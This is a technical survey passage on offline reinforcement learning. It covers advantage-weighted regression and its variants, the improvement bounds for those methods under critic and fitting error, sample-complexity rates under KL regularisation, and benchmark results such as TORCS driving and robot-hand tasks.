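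Suppose there is only one state, every action leads back to it, and actions a, b and c give rewards of -0.594, 0.406 and 1.406. With gamma = 0.99 and mu as before, the action values are again 0, 1 and 2. The discounted visits add up to 100, so the target policy at lambda = 1 raises the return by about 50, from 0.6 to about 51.

Lowering the temperature always raises the expected advantage within a state, but it can lower the return. Suppose the first decision is between Y, which gives a reward of 0.6, and X, which leads to a second decision with a reward of 1 or 0. If mu picks each action with equal probability, X has value 0.5 under mu and the average return is 0.55. At lambda = 0.1, the target policy goes to X 27% of the time and almost always picks the better action there, for a return of 0.71. As lambda approaches zero, it always goes to Y and gets 0.6. Both policies beat mu, as the theorem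 requires, but the sharper one does worse because it avoids X based on its value under mu, even though X is worth 1 once the policy picks the better action there.

The theorem requires the advantages of mu, the policy in the formula. When several policies collected the dataset, the average recorded return after an action mixes their returns and is generally not the action value of any one of them. The critic in AWAC estimates the advantages of the policy being trained rather than of mu, so the theorem does not directly apply there either.

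### Weights other than the exponential

The argument hardly uses the exponential. Wang and colleagues prove a more general version as their Proposition 1. Let the new policy satisfy

g(pi(a|s)) = g(mu(a|s)) + h(s, A(s,a))

where g is an increasing function and h increases with the advantage. Then the new policy's value is at least mu's in every state. Choosing g = ln and h = A/lambda - ln Z(s) recovers pi*.

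The new policy pi gives an action more probability than the dataset policy mu does when the action's advantage exceeds some threshold c(s), and less when its advantage is below c(s). So (pi(a|s) - mu(a|s)) × (A(s,a) - c(s)) is never negative. When we sum this product over actions, c(s) drops out because both policies' probabilities add up to one. The expected advantage under pi is therefore at least as high as under mu.

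In *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator*, Frans, Park and colleagues (2025) prove directly that any bounded, non-negative weight f(A) that never decreases as the advantage A grows gives a policy at least as good as mu. Their proof draws two actions independently from mu. The action with the higher advantage has at least as high a weight, so the difference in advantage times the difference in weight is never negative. The average of that product is twice the average of A f(A), because A averages zero. Dividing the average of A f(A) by the average weight gives the new policy's expected advantage, which is therefore at least zero.

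This result covers the implementation's cap on the weights, since min(exp(A/lambda), 20) never decreases as A grows, and it also covers a filter that keeps only actions with non-negative advantage. Capping can lose much of the improvement, but it cannot push the new policy's expected Q below mu's. If a stricter filter rejects every action in a state, the new policy is undefined there, so *Latent Action Policies from Suboptimal Data* (2026) keeps the old policy in such states.

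*Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum* (Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues, 2021) proves what happens over many rounds of reward-weighted regression, the ancestor of AWR that weights actions by return. It uses weights proportional to Q and assumes all rewards are positive. The new policy is then mu(a|s) Q(s,a)/V(s), and its expected Q exceeds V(s) by the variance of Q divided by V(s), so the value rises strictly in any state where the actions differ in Q. The size of the gain depends on where zero lies on the reward scale. Adding 1 to the three action values gives a gain of 0.44/1.6 = 0.28, and adding 10 gives 0.44/10.6 = 0.04. With exponential weights, a constant added to every action value cancels in Z(s), so the gain stays the same.

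Štrupl and colleagues show that repeating the update leads to an optimal policy if values are exact, the policy can take any form in each state, and each round evaluates the policy from the round before. They also note that, contrary to an earlier claim by Peters and Schaal, passing rewards through a positive, increasing function can change the optimal policy.

Offline, the learner cannot collect data from each new policy, so if its critic is fitted to recorded returns, it gets only one round of improvement. This may forgo a large part of the possible gain. For exponential weights without a randomness bonus, *Fast Global Convergence of Natural Policy Gradient Methods with Entropy Regularization* cites a guarantee of reaching within epsilon of the optimal return in 2/((1 - gamma)^2 epsilon) rounds. With rewards between 0 and 1 and gamma = 0.99, the maximum possible return is 100, and getting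 within 1 of the optimum could take as many as 20,000 rounds. A single round is guaranteed only not to make the policy worse.

### When the critic is wrong

Suppose the critic's estimate, written A_hat, is within e of the true advantage for every action that mu takes in a state. Let pi be the target policy built from A_hat. The logarithm step works for any numbers in the exponent, so

(average of A_hat under pi) - (average of A_hat under mu) = lambda × [KL(pi || mu) + KL(mu || pi)]

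Replacing A_hat with A changes each average on the left by at most e, and the average of A under mu is zero. Therefore

sum over a of pi(a|s) A(s,a) ≥ lambda × [KL(pi || mu) + KL(mu || pi)] - 2e ≥ lambda KL(pi || mu) - 2e

The critic's errors on actions outside the data have no effect, because pi gives those actions no probability. An error shared by every action in the state also has no effect, because it cancels between the two averages. *Greedification Operators for Policy Optimization* (Chan, Silva and colleagues, 2021) derives a corresponding identity for a related method, in which the harm from the critic's errors is its average error on the new policy's actions minus its average error on the old policy's.

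The middle expression is the gain that the critic predicts, minus 2e. This gain grows as lambda falls, so on this bound alone a low lambda looks safer. If the critic's estimates equal the advantages in the three-action state, improvement is certain for e below 0.25 at lambda = 1, and for e below 0.66 at lambda = 0.25. If lambda is very high, the policy barely changes, so the predicted gain is close to zero and the bound cannot guarantee improvement.

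But the full penalty of 2e applies only if the policy has abandoned mu's actions entirely. If only a fraction TV of the probability has moved between actions (the total variation distance), the penalty is at most 2e × TV, which shrinks as the temperature rises. For example, a critic might rate a, b and c at 1.1, 1.0 and 0.9 when their true values are 0, 1 and 2. At lambda = 1 the resulting policy has an expected Q of 0.56, a loss of 0.04 against mu. At lambda = 0.05 it has an expected Q of 0.10, a loss of 0.50. A lower temperature therefore amplifies the effect of the critic's ranking, whether good or bad. Choosing the temperature well requires knowing how accurate the critic is, which is hard to learn from the dataset alone.

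Over an episode the errors can add up to 2e/(1 - gamma), which is 10 for e = 0.05 and gamma = 0.99, and the error bound e has to hold in the states that the new policy visits. Errors also compound when a learner repeats the update with a new critic each round. *Fast Global Convergence of Natural Policy Gradient Methods with Entropy Regularization* shows that, with the most favourable step size, an error of delta in every round leads to a final error in the action values of up to 2 gamma delta/(1 - gamma)^2. At gamma = 0.99 that is nearly 20,000 delta. With rewards between 0 and 1, no return exceeds 100, so the bound is informative only if the critic is accurate to about 0.005.

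### When the network does not match the target

Everything so far concerns an exact reweighting of mu. A robot runs the trained network pi_theta, which is only an approximation. Wang and colleagues give a bound for it in their Proposition 2. With their notation converted to lambda, it is

J(pi_theta) - J(mu) ≥ - sqrt(2) M sqrt(delta_1)/(1 - gamma) + lambda delta_2/(1 - gamma) - sqrt(2) gamma E sqrt(delta_2)/(1 - gamma)^2

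- The first term is the cost of an imperfect fit. Delta_1 is the KL divergence between pi_theta and pi*, in whichever direction is smaller, averaged over the states that pi* visits. M is the largest advantage, positive or negative, that any action has relative to pi_theta.
- The second term is the gain from reweighting. Delta_2 is KL(pi* || mu), averaged over the states that mu visits.
- The third term is a charge for the change in visited states. E is the largest absolute value, over all states, of the expected advantage of pi*.

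In the one-state task with gamma = 0.99 and lambda = 1, delta_2 is 0.26 and E is 0.50. If the fit is perfect, delta_1 is zero, the second term is 0.26/0.01 = 26, and the third is about 3,578. The bound then guarantees that the return falls by at most about 3,550.

That guarantees nothing, because the worst possible policy in this task, which always takes action a, loses only 60 relative to mu. The exact identity gives a change of +50.

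The two results differ because their proofs average the expected advantage of pi* over different states. Proposition 2 uses the states mu visits, then subtracts a penalty in case pi* visits other states, where it assumes worst-case advantages. The penalty depends only on how much the action probabilities changed, so the bound subtracts it even in the one-state task, where pi* cannot visit any other state. The exact proof uses the states pi* visits and needs no penalty, because the expected advantage of pi* is non-negative in every state.

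Even with a perfect fit, the bound can be positive only when delta_2 is below (1 - gamma)^2/(2 gamma^2), or about 0.00005 nats at gamma = 0.99. In the one-state task, this requires a lambda above about 130. The weights then lie between 0.995 and 1.011, so the method is nearly the same as behaviour cloning.

The first term is useful on its own, because its proof compares pi_theta with pi* and does not involve mu. Combining it with the exact identity gives a much better bound:

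J(pi_theta) - J(mu) ≥ sum over s of d_pi*(s) × lambda × [KL(pi* || mu) + KL(mu || pi*)] - sqrt(2) M sqrt(delta_1)/(1 - gamma)

In the one-state task M is at most 2, so the fitting error reduces the gain of 50 by at most 283 × sqrt(delta_1). The trained network is certain to beat mu if delta_1 is below 0.03 nats. The remaining difficulty is that delta_1 is an average over the states that pi* visits, while training reduces the error on the states in the dataset. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch and call their sampling from mu's states a heuristic approximation.

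### Getting closer to the target can make the policy worse

These bounds require a small fitting error, but a network that is still training, or that is too simple to represent pi*, may have reduced the error without making it small. If a policy is closer to pi* than mu is, whether it improves on mu depends on the direction of the KL divergence.

Chan and colleagues study policy improvement for methods that alternate between evaluating a policy and moving it towards better actions, a step they call greedification. Their target is proportional to exp(Q/tau), with no factor of mu, and they measure improvement by a return that includes a bonus for randomness, scaled by tau. They compare the reverse KL, KL(pi_theta || target), with the forward KL, KL(target || pi_theta), the direction AWR minimises.

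For the reverse KL, Chan and colleagues prove that, with exact action values, the improvement in this return is tau/(1 - gamma) times the average reduction in reverse KL over the states that the new policy visits. The return therefore improves if and only if this average KL falls, so a network does not have to reach the target or improve in every state. If the learner can measure the reduction only on the old policy's states, they add the condition that KL(new || old) is at most alpha in every state, and subtract a penalty proportional to sqrt(alpha) times the largest possible value. That penalty is usually large, for the same reason as the third term of Proposition 2.

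The reverse-KL result carries over to AWR's target. Substituting the formula for pi* into KL(pi || pi*) and rearranging gives, for any policy pi that takes only actions mu takes,

sum over a of pi(a|s) A(s,a) = lambda × [KL(pi || mu) + KL(mu || pi*) - KL(pi || pi*)]

If pi is at least as close to pi* as mu is, meaning KL(pi || pi*) <= KL(mu || pi*), then the expected advantage under pi is at least lambda KL(pi || mu). If this holds in every state, then by the policy improvement theorem, pi's ordinary return, without any bonus, is at least as high as mu's.

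For the forward KL, Chan and colleagues construct a counterexample with one state and two actions, whose rewards are -1 and +1. The old policy nearly always takes the good action, and the new one nearly always takes the bad action. The target gives the bad action some fixed probability, and the forward KL includes that probability times the log of its ratio to the policy's probability of the bad action. As the old policy's probability of the bad action goes to zero, this term grows without limit, while the new policy's forward KL stays finite. The new policy therefore eventually has the lower forward KL, despite being far worse.

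The effect does not need extreme policies. At tau = 1, the target takes the bad action 12% of the time. An old policy that takes it 0.2% of the time has a forward KL of 0.38 nats, while a policy that takes each action half the time has 0.33. Switching from the first to the second therefore counts as progress by forward KL, although the average reward per step drops from 0.996 to 0.

In this form the example does not apply to AWR, because AWR's target contains mu. If mu almost never takes the bad action, neither does pi*. But a similar reversal occurs in the three-action state at lambda = 0.25, where pi* takes c 93% of the time:

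| Policy | a | b | c | Forward KL, KL(pi* \|\| pi) | Reverse KL, KL(pi \|\| pi*) | Expected Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour policy mu | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 1.95 | 3.37 | 0.60 |
| Alternative | 0.76 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 1.86 | 4.53 | 0.36 |
| Target pi* | 0.002 | 0.068 | 0.930 | 0 | 0 | 1.93 |

The alternative takes the worst action three times out of four, but its forward KL is lower than mu's because it takes c slightly more often. The forward KL gives c 93% of the weight, so it hardly depends on how the policy divides the rest of its probability. The reverse KL weights each action by how often the policy takes it, and is much higher for the alternative than for mu.

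A network that could represent any policy would, if trained to convergence, pass through such intermediate points and end at pi*. The danger applies to a network that cannot represent pi*, such as one limited to a single Gaussian when pi* has two peaks.

Chan and colleagues give conditions, for a finite set of actions, under which a lower forward KL does imply improvement:

- The old policy's reverse KL must be at least its forward KL plus the entropy (a measure of randomness) of the target, on average over the new policy's states.
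- The forward KL must not rise in any state.
- The forward KL that remains must, on average, be below a limit that depends on tau, on the largest action value and on how far the first condition is exceeded.

They computed the required reduction in forward KL for random problems with five actions, starting from policies at various distances from the target. At many temperatures, the forward KL had to fall almost to zero. They describe the bound as very conservative.

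A simpler test works in the three-action state. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance between two policies is at most the square root of half their KL divergence, in either direction. Action values in that state span 2, so a fitting error of k nats lowers the expected value by at most 2 × sqrt(k/2). At lambda = 1 the gain is 0.50, so the fitted policy still improves on mu if k is below 0.13, about half of mu's forward KL of 0.26. At lambda = 0.25 the limit is 0.88, and mu's forward KL is 1.95. Reducing the forward KL from mu's value by a little over half is therefore enough here, but the alternative policy in the table reduced it by only 5%.

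Another result in the same paper bounds the reverse KL by the forward KL times a factor that grows logarithmically with the largest ratio between the trained policy's probability and the target's. The factor therefore stays moderate when the two policies favour roughly the same actions. In AWR, however, the target gives zero probability to actions that mu never takes, while a Gaussian trained policy gives every action some probability. The ratio is then infinite, and the bound no longer limits the reverse KL.

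Chan and colleagues found that in small problems with continuous actions, the best policy under the forward KL could be worse than the best under the reverse KL, though training with the reverse KL sometimes got stuck at a poor solution. The two performed similarly on a set of standard benchmark tasks. They attribute this to the action values in those tasks, which mostly have a single peak, so the direction of the KL matters little. This suggests that the risk in the counterexample is real but depends on the shape of the target and the flexibility of the network.

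### Which policy and which states

The results differ in which policy they cover, what has to be small, and on which states.

| Result | Policy it covers | What has to be small | On which states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy improvement with exact advantages, including the general weights of Wang and colleagues and Frans and colleagues | pi*, or another exact reweighting of mu | Nothing | |
| Bound with critic error e | The target built from estimated advantages | The critic's error on mu's actions | Those the new policy visits |
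| Proposition 2 of Wang and colleagues | The trained network | The distance from pi* to mu, and from the network to pi* | Mu's for the first, those of pi* for the second |
| Reverse-KL result of Chan and colleagues | The trained network | Reverse KL to the target, compared with the old policy's | Those the new policy visits |
| The same, on old data | The trained network | Also KL(new \|\| old), in every state | The old policy's |

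Training with AWR's loss minimizes the forward KL from pi* to the network on mu's states, with each state weighted by Z(s). No row of the table covers that combination. The closeness limit that Peng and colleagues rely on does not supply the missing guarantee, because it applies to pi* and not to the network.

The mismatch in states is the harder one to fix. Even an average forward KL of 0.01 nats over mu's states allows an error of 1 nat in a state that makes up 1% of mu's visits. If the better actions lead to that state, pi* may spend most of its time there. A low training loss therefore guarantees improvement only if the dataset contains enough visits to the states that the improved policy reaches.

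## How much data the guarantees require

The improvement proofs take the critic's error as given, whereas a finite-sample guarantee starts from the size of the dataset. Under such a guarantee, a policy learned from at least n independent examples scores within a chosen gap of the best policy with a probability of, say, 95%. The remaining 5% allows for unlucky datasets, such as one in which most of the bad grips happened to succeed.

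The useful part of such a result is how n grows as the gap shrinks. The formulas below leave out constant factors and logarithms, so they give this growth rate but not the number of recordings a robot would need. Most of the sharp results concern contextual bandits, which are single-decision tasks where the learner sees a state, picks an action, and receives a noisy reward whose average lies between 0 and 1. The action value is the average reward, so the critic does not have to bootstrap.

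### Covering one policy or all of them

The concentrability coefficient C of a policy measures how thinly the data cover it. In a single-decision task, C is the largest value of pi(a|s)/mu(a|s) over all states and actions.

Suppose the operator now pinches the rim once in a thousand grips and still hooks the handle a quarter of the time. A policy that always hooks has C = 4, and a thousand recorded grips contain about 250 examples of its grip. A policy that always pinches has C = 1,000, and the same recordings contain about one.

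All-policy concentrability assumes that C is bounded for every policy the learner might consider, here by 1,000. Single-policy concentrability requires a bound only for the policy the learner is aiming at, so if that policy always hooks, the bound is 4. If the operator never pinched, the all-policy bound would be infinite, but the single-policy bound would still be 4. In longer tasks, C compares how often the two policies visit each state-action pair, so the data must cover the relevant states as well as the actions.

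Exponential weighting limits how large C can get. The ratio pi*(a|s)/mu(a|s) is exp(r/lambda)/Z(s), where the reward r can replace the advantage because the baseline cancels. Average rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the numerator is at most exp(1/lambda), and Z(s), the average of exp(r/lambda) under mu, is at least 1. The target policy's C is therefore at most exp(1/lambda), as Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025) note in *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*.

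This limit is 2.7 at lambda = 1, 55 at lambda = 0.25 and 485 million at lambda = 0.05. The ratio for an action also cannot exceed 1/mu(a|s), because a probability cannot exceed 1. This second limit is 4 for hooking, and it matters more at low temperatures. Over several decisions the ratios can multiply. If the target policy takes each of ten required actions three times as often as mu does, it completes the sequence about 59,000 times as often.

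### Fast rates under KL regularisation

The recent results score a policy by a regularised objective:

expected reward - lambda × KL(pi || mu)

AWR's target policy pi* maximises this objective, and any other policy pi falls short of the maximum by exactly lambda × KL(pi || pi*), averaged over states.

Suppose there are two actions and the critic's estimate of the difference between their rewards is off by 0.1. A learner that picks the action with the higher estimate can lose up to 0.1 in expected reward. If it instead builds the exponential policy from the same estimates, its regularised score is at most 0.1^2/(8 lambda) below the maximum, or 0.00125 at lambda = 1. Halving the critic's error halves the first bound but quarters the second, because the regularised objective is smooth and nearly flat around its maximum.

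The critic's error comes from averaging noisy rewards, so it shrinks in proportion to 1/sqrt(n). The unregularised learner therefore needs data in proportion to 1/gap^2, and the regularised learner in proportion to 1/gap. The regularised learner's advantage depends on lambda. At lambda = 0.01 the formula gives 0.125, which is more than the most the learner can lose, 0.1.

Ji, Di and colleagues (2026), in *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*, work out the rate at every strength of regularisation. With K state-action pairs, the learner needs

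n ≈ K C / (gap × max(gap, lambda))

where C is the coefficient of the target policy. For a fixed C, shrinking the gap from 0.1 to 0.01 takes 10 times as much data at lambda = 1, 20 times as much at lambda = 0.05 and 100 times as much as lambda approaches zero.

Ji and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can improve on this formula by more than logarithmic factors. For strong regularisation, they construct tasks in which many actions have rewards slightly above or below 1/2, by too little to detect from the data. The target policy takes all of these actions about equally often, so every misjudged reward adds to the gap. For weak regularisation, they use tasks in which a third of the actions tie for best and the data cover all actions equally. The regularised target spreads over all the best actions, which keeps C near 3 however many actions there are, but the learner still has to separate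 the good actions from the bad.

### What pessimism adds

These rates require a change to the critic. The reason lies in an inequality from Zhao and colleagues, where r_hat is the estimated reward:

gap ≤ (1/lambda) × average of (r_hat - r)^2 under an intermediate policy

The intermediate policy reweights mu exponentially, using a blend of the true and estimated rewards. If the critic overestimates a rarely recorded action, this policy may take that action often. Its ratio to mu is still at most exp(1/lambda), so a plain critic needs data in proportion to exp(1/lambda)/(lambda × gap). Ji and colleagues list an earlier result of this form for learning without pessimism. At lambda = 0.05, exp(1/lambda) is the 485 million given above.

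Pessimism means lowering each reward estimate by a margin that reflects its uncertainty, so that it is below the true reward with high probability. The average squared error is then largest when the blend consists entirely of true rewards. In that case the intermediate policy is pi*, so the data only needs to cover pi*. A state-action pair recorded n rho(s) mu(a|s) times, where rho(s) is the frequency of the state, has a squared error of about one over that count. Weighted by rho(s) pi*(a|s), this error is at most C/n per pair and KC/n in total. Dividing by lambda gives the fast rate.

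The algorithm that Ji and colleagues analyse subtracts a margin of sqrt(4 ln(2K/delta)/N) from the average reward of a pair recorded N times, where delta is the allowed probability of failure. In the three-grip example, delta is 0.05, lambda is 0.25, and the recorded averages happen to equal the true values, 0.45 for wrapping and 0.81 for hooking. After 1,000 grips, the margins are 0.16 for wrapping and 0.28 for hooking, and the learned policy hooks 47% of the time, compared with 58% for the exact target. After 40 grips, the margins are 0.80 and 1.38, and the policy hooks 12% of the time, less than the operator's 25%. Pessimism improves the worst case, but on a small dataset it can steer the policy away from a good action because the operator seldom took it.

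Zhao and colleagues checked their rates on simulated two-action tasks, averaging 100 trials per point. The gap shrank roughly in proportion to 1/n, and poorer coverage raised it. They also ran tests on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, using data from two policies. One chose actions uniformly at random, and the other did so half the time and otherwise chose a fixed action. The two datasets gave clearly different gaps at small sample sizes, but the difference shrank as the data grew.

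They also prove that some other divergences need neither pessimism nor a coverage assumption. One is the chi-squared divergence, which averages the squared difference between pi/mu and 1. The optimal weights are then zero below some reward and grow linearly above it, so pi/mu is at most 1 + 1/lambda, which is 21 at lambda = 0.05. The gap then depends on the critic's average squared error on the data, which least-squares training minimises.

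### Several decisions in a row

In longer tasks the critic has to bootstrap. Hao, Jiang and Qiu (2026), in *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization*, study Q-learning with a table of values and episodes of H steps. They replace the maximum in the Q-learning target with a soft maximum,

V(s) = lambda ln( sum over a of mu(a|s) exp(Q(s,a)/lambda) )

When the policy inside the sum is the behaviour policy, an action absent from the data has no effect on V, however high its estimated value. The theorems also allow a different reference policy in the sum, but then the data must cover the actions that policy takes.

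The table gives the number of recorded transitions each method needs, where S is the number of states and K is the number of state-action pairs. Hao and colleagues cite the result in the first row from earlier work.

| Offline Q-learning method | Transitions needed |
|---|---|
| Pessimistic, without regularisation | H^4 S C / gap^2 |
| KL-regularised, plain critic | exp(H(H+1)/lambda) × H^8 K C / (lambda × gap) |
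| KL-regularised, pessimistic critic | H^7 K C / (lambda × gap) |

For ten steps and lambda = 1, the exponential in the second row is about 6 × 10^47. Raising lambda to 110 would reduce it to e, but the weights would then differ by no more than about 10%, and the target policy would barely differ from the reference policy. Pessimism removes the exponential factor at any lambda.

The powers of H also affect how much data is required. If C is the same in both rows, the third row's guarantee requires less data than the first row's only when the gap is below lambda / (H^3 × number of actions). With ten steps, three actions and lambda = 1, that threshold is about 0.0003, compared with a maximum return of 10. The comparison between rows is rough because, as Hao and colleagues point out, they use different scores.

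Some of this dependence on H probably comes from the method of proof. In *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, Liu (2026) studies an easier setting, in which the learner can request a sample from any state-action pair and so has no coverage problem. With H = 1/(1 - gamma), the number of samples required is K H^3/(gap × max(gap, lambda)). The factor H^3 is the same as without regularisation, and no algorithm can do better over a wide range of gaps. In simulations of a small task with H = 40, the gap fell as 1/sqrt(n) up to about H^3/lambda^2 samples per pair and as 1/n beyond that.

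### Regularised score and actual return

The fast rates apply to the regularised objective, not to the return, which is what matters in practice. In the three-action state at lambda = 1, the exact target policy has a regularised gap of zero, but its expected Q is 1.10, compared with 2 for always taking action c.

A lower temperature brings the regularised and unregularised objectives closer together but slows the rate. Liu shows that guaranteeing a small gap to the unregularised optimum requires a lambda of about gap/(H ln(number of actions)), so the 1/gap^2 data requirement returns. At high temperatures, the regularised problem is too easy to be informative. For a single decision with rewards between 0 and 1, mu is within 1/(8 lambda) of the best regularised score. At lambda = 1, behaviour cloning therefore has a regularised gap of at most 0.125 without using any reward data.

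### Penalising the divergence in the other order

Another way to stay close to the data is to subtract lambda × KL(mu || pi) from the expected reward, which makes the objective expected reward plus lambda times the behaviour-cloning objective. Prudencio and colleagues describe an algorithm by Fujimoto and Gu that likewise adds a behaviour-cloning term to an existing method's policy step.

The solution has weights that are not exponential:

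pi*(a|s) = lambda mu(a|s) / (c(s) - r(s,a))

The number c(s) is larger than every reward in the state and makes the probabilities add up to one. In the mug example, this policy hooks 60% of the time at lambda = 0.25, close to the 58% under exponential weights. At lambda = 0.05, it hooks 90% of the time, compared with 99.8% under exponential weights. Wrapping keeps more probability than under exponential weights because KL(mu || pi) penalises dropping recorded actions.

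Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026) prove the first 1/gap rate for this objective in *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability*. Their pessimistic algorithm needs data in proportion to K C^2/(lambda × gap). The lower bound is K/(lambda × gap), so it remains open how the data requirement must depend on C. When regularisation is weak, the 1/gap^2 rate returns. They assume that mu gives every action some probability, because the forward-KL penalty alone would not rule out actions missing from the data.

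### Weights for states as well as actions

AWR's weights change how often the policy takes each action, but they do not focus training on the states that the improved policy would visit. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realizability and Single-policy Concentrability*, Zhan, Huang and colleagues (2022) analyse PRO-RL, an algorithm whose weights do both. Its weight w(s,a) is a density ratio, which is how often the target policy visits a state-action pair divided by how often the pair appears in the data.

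The algorithm searches for the visit frequencies that maximise expected reward minus lambda times a penalty on the ratios w(s,a). The policy can enter a state only as often as its earlier actions lead there, and a value function v(s) acts as the Lagrange multiplier for this constraint. The algorithm picks w from one class of functions and v from another by solving a max-min problem. The policy is then proportional to mu(a|s) w(s,a).

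Zhan and colleagues give an example of why the penalty is needed. From the first state, action L leads to state B, and action R leads to state C. Both B and C are worth 1 to an optimal policy, but in C only one of two actions earns the reward, and the data contain no actions from C. Without the penalty, L and R are tied even with infinite data, so the algorithm may choose R and then pick the wrong action in C. With the penalty, the correct v is lower at C than at B, so the algorithm prefers L.

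The guarantee rests on three main assumptions:

- The data cover the visits of the regularised optimal policy, with a bounded ratio.
- The first class of functions contains the true density ratio.
- The second class contains the matching value function.

Earlier analyses needed either data covering all policies or a class of functions that stays closed under every training update. The penalty also has to be strongly convex with a bounded slope. A quadratic penalty meets these conditions, but KL doesn't because its slope is infinite where the ratio is zero.

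PRO-RL's drawback is its slow rate. To come within a given gap of the regularised optimal policy's actual return, it needs data in proportion to 1/gap^4. To come within the same gap of the unregularised optimum, it needs data in proportion to 1/gap^6, so halving the gap takes 64 times as much data. Zhan and colleagues get a rate of 1/gap^2 without any regularisation penalty, but only if the data cover every state that any policy visits and the optimal policy visits every state in the data often enough.

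When mu is unknown, they extract the policy by behaviour cloning weighted by w(s,a). This adds only 1/gap^2 to the data requirement, which is small compared with the data needed to learn the weights. They minimise a weighted total variation distance, whereas AWR maximises the weighted log-probability, because their theory shows only that the learned weights are close to the true ones on average. That is not enough to bound a KL divergence.

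### How AWR differs from the analysed algorithms

The bandit and Q-learning algorithms above compute the exponential policy exactly, using a known reference policy and a critic that is either a table or an exact least-squares fit from a class containing the true function. AWR instead fits a network to weighted examples, omits Z(s) and subtracts no margin for uncertainty. Because it subtracts no margin, the closest bandit result is the one for a plain critic, which has a factor of exp(1/lambda).

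AWR's bias from using single recorded returns remains even with unlimited data and a perfect fit. In the mug example at lambda = 0.25, this bias leaves a regularised gap of 0.25 × KL(pi || pi*), or about 0.023, so neither a 1/gap nor a 1/gap^2 rate applies below that level. An accurate learned Q removes this limit, but none of these theorems covers a neural Q-network trained by bootstrapping.

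## Benchmark tests of complete algorithms

The evidence that weighted regression works in practice therefore comes from experiments. Most of them test a complete algorithm with its own advantage estimator and its own weights, and a good score can come from either. The algorithm is usually compared with behaviour cloning on the same dataset. A cloned policy scores roughly the same as the behaviour policy, so an algorithm that clearly beats cloning has probably improved on that policy.

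### Recorded returns: MARWIL and AWR

MARWIL weights each action by exp(A/lambda) and estimates A from the recorded return. Wang and colleagues tested it in 2018 on TORCS, a car-racing simulator. The network took a 64 × 64 image of the screen as input and output a steering angle. The reward was the car's speed at each moment, and a crash subtracted one point and ended the race. The dataset held ten races steered by a simple rule that keeps the car from crashing and ten steered at random.

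They also trained a policy with the linear weight 1 + A/lambda.

| Temperature | Exponential weight (MARWIL) | Linear weight |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite (behaviour cloning) | 2,710 | 2,710 |
| 4 | 5,583 | 6,396 |
| 2 | 6,832 | 6,735 |
| 1.33 | 7,670 | 6,758 |
| 1 | 9,492 | 7,152 |

At lambda = 1, the linear weight gained 4,442 points over cloning, and the exponential weight gained another 2,340. So about two thirds of the improvement came from using the advantages at all, and one third from making the weight exponential instead of linear. The best score came at the lowest temperature tested, so a lower one might have done better. Half the races in the data were well driven, so the result shows that the weights can separate good driving from bad, but not that the policy drives better than the rule.

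A simulated football game, Half Field Offense, gave a noisier test. One agent tries to score in an empty goal by dashing, turning and kicking. At each step, a policy that always scores chose the action with a probability between 10% and 50%, and a random policy chose it otherwise. Extra noise was then added. MARWIL scored more reliably than cloning at every noise level. It also beat a policy-gradient method that corrected for off-policy data with the ratio pi/mu, even though that method had the exact probabilities mu(a|s). Wang and colleagues warn against comparing any of these policies with the behaviour policy. Their network used a bell curve of fixed width, so a cloned policy could act with less noise than the policy it copied, which makes its score an imperfect estimate of the behaviour policy's score.

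Wang and colleagues also trained MARWIL on millions of human replays of the mobile game King of Glory. In a private test, the resulting agent reached the level of an experienced player in one-on-one matches.

A year later, AWR replaced the plain recorded return with TD(lambda), which blends recorded rewards with the value network's predictions. Call the mixing constant m, since its usual name clashes with the temperature. Working backwards through an episode, the estimated return is

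R_t = r_t + gamma × [(1 - m) V(s_{t+1}) + m R_{t+1}]

With m = 1 this is the recorded return, and with m = 0 it is one reward plus a prediction.

Peng and colleagues removed the parts of AWR one at a time in online training, where the agent collects its own data. Removing the baseline or the data from earlier policies hurt performance most, and replacing TD(lambda) with plain recorded returns hurt it less. Reward-weighted regression, the older method without any of these additions, scored 605 on the one-legged Hopper, compared with 3,405 for AWR. These online tests do not measure how much the baseline contributes on a fixed dataset.

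For the offline test, Peng and colleagues ran AWR unchanged on one million steps per task, collected by a policy that another algorithm had already trained. AWR matched or beat that policy. It did about as well as BCQ (Fujimoto and colleagues) and BEAR (Kumar and colleagues), which are more complicated methods. Cloning was also a strong competitor and often beat standard off-policy algorithms. A dataset from a single trained policy contains fewer bad actions to reject than a mixed one, so this was a mild test of the weights.

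### A bootstrapped critic: AWAC and CRR

Weighting actions by single returns, which overweights the riskier grip in the mug example, can even make a policy worse than its data. Wang, Novikov and colleagues (2020), in *Critic Regularized Regression*, give an example with a risky lever, which gives a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a safe lever, which always gives 0.9. Two thirds of the recorded pulls are on the risky lever, so the average reward in the data is 0.63.

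With single returns, a winning pull of the risky lever has an advantage of +0.37, and a pull of the safe lever has +0.27. The weighted policy then pulls the risky lever exp(0.1/lambda) + exp(-0.9/lambda) times as often as the safe one. That ratio is always at least 1.38, so the policy pulls the worse lever more often at every temperature. At lambda = 0.05, with no cap on the weights, it pulls the risky lever 88% of the time and earns 0.55 on average, less than the data earned. A cap of 20 helps here because both weights reach it, so the policy pulls each lever half the time. The proofs of improvement assume true advantages, and the policy does worse than its data because single returns don't provide them. If a Q-function predicted the average payoffs of 0.5 and 0.9, the same weighting would favour the safe lever almost every time.

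AWAC and CRR (critic regularized regression), both from 2020, learn such a Q-function by bootstrapping from the current policy's actions.

AWAC keeps AWR's exponential weight, so a comparison between them mostly tests the critic. Nair and colleagues compared them on robots that start from old data and continue learning through practice. For a simulated five-fingered hand, the data were 25 human demonstrations per task and 500 attempts by a policy cloned from those demonstrations. The reward was 1 for success and 0 otherwise. AWAC mastered rotating a pen after 120,000 steps of practice, equivalent to 20 minutes. It also learned to open a door and to move a ball to a target, which most of the other methods failed to do in the time allowed. On HalfCheetah, AWR learned about ten times more slowly than the bootstrapped methods.

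But most of this advantage appeared during practice. In a task where a robot arm pushed an object, the old data came from 500 random attempts. Many of the methods began practice at about the same level, and AWAC outperformed them only afterwards. The experiments are therefore better evidence of how well a bootstrapped critic learns from new data than of how much it adds offline.

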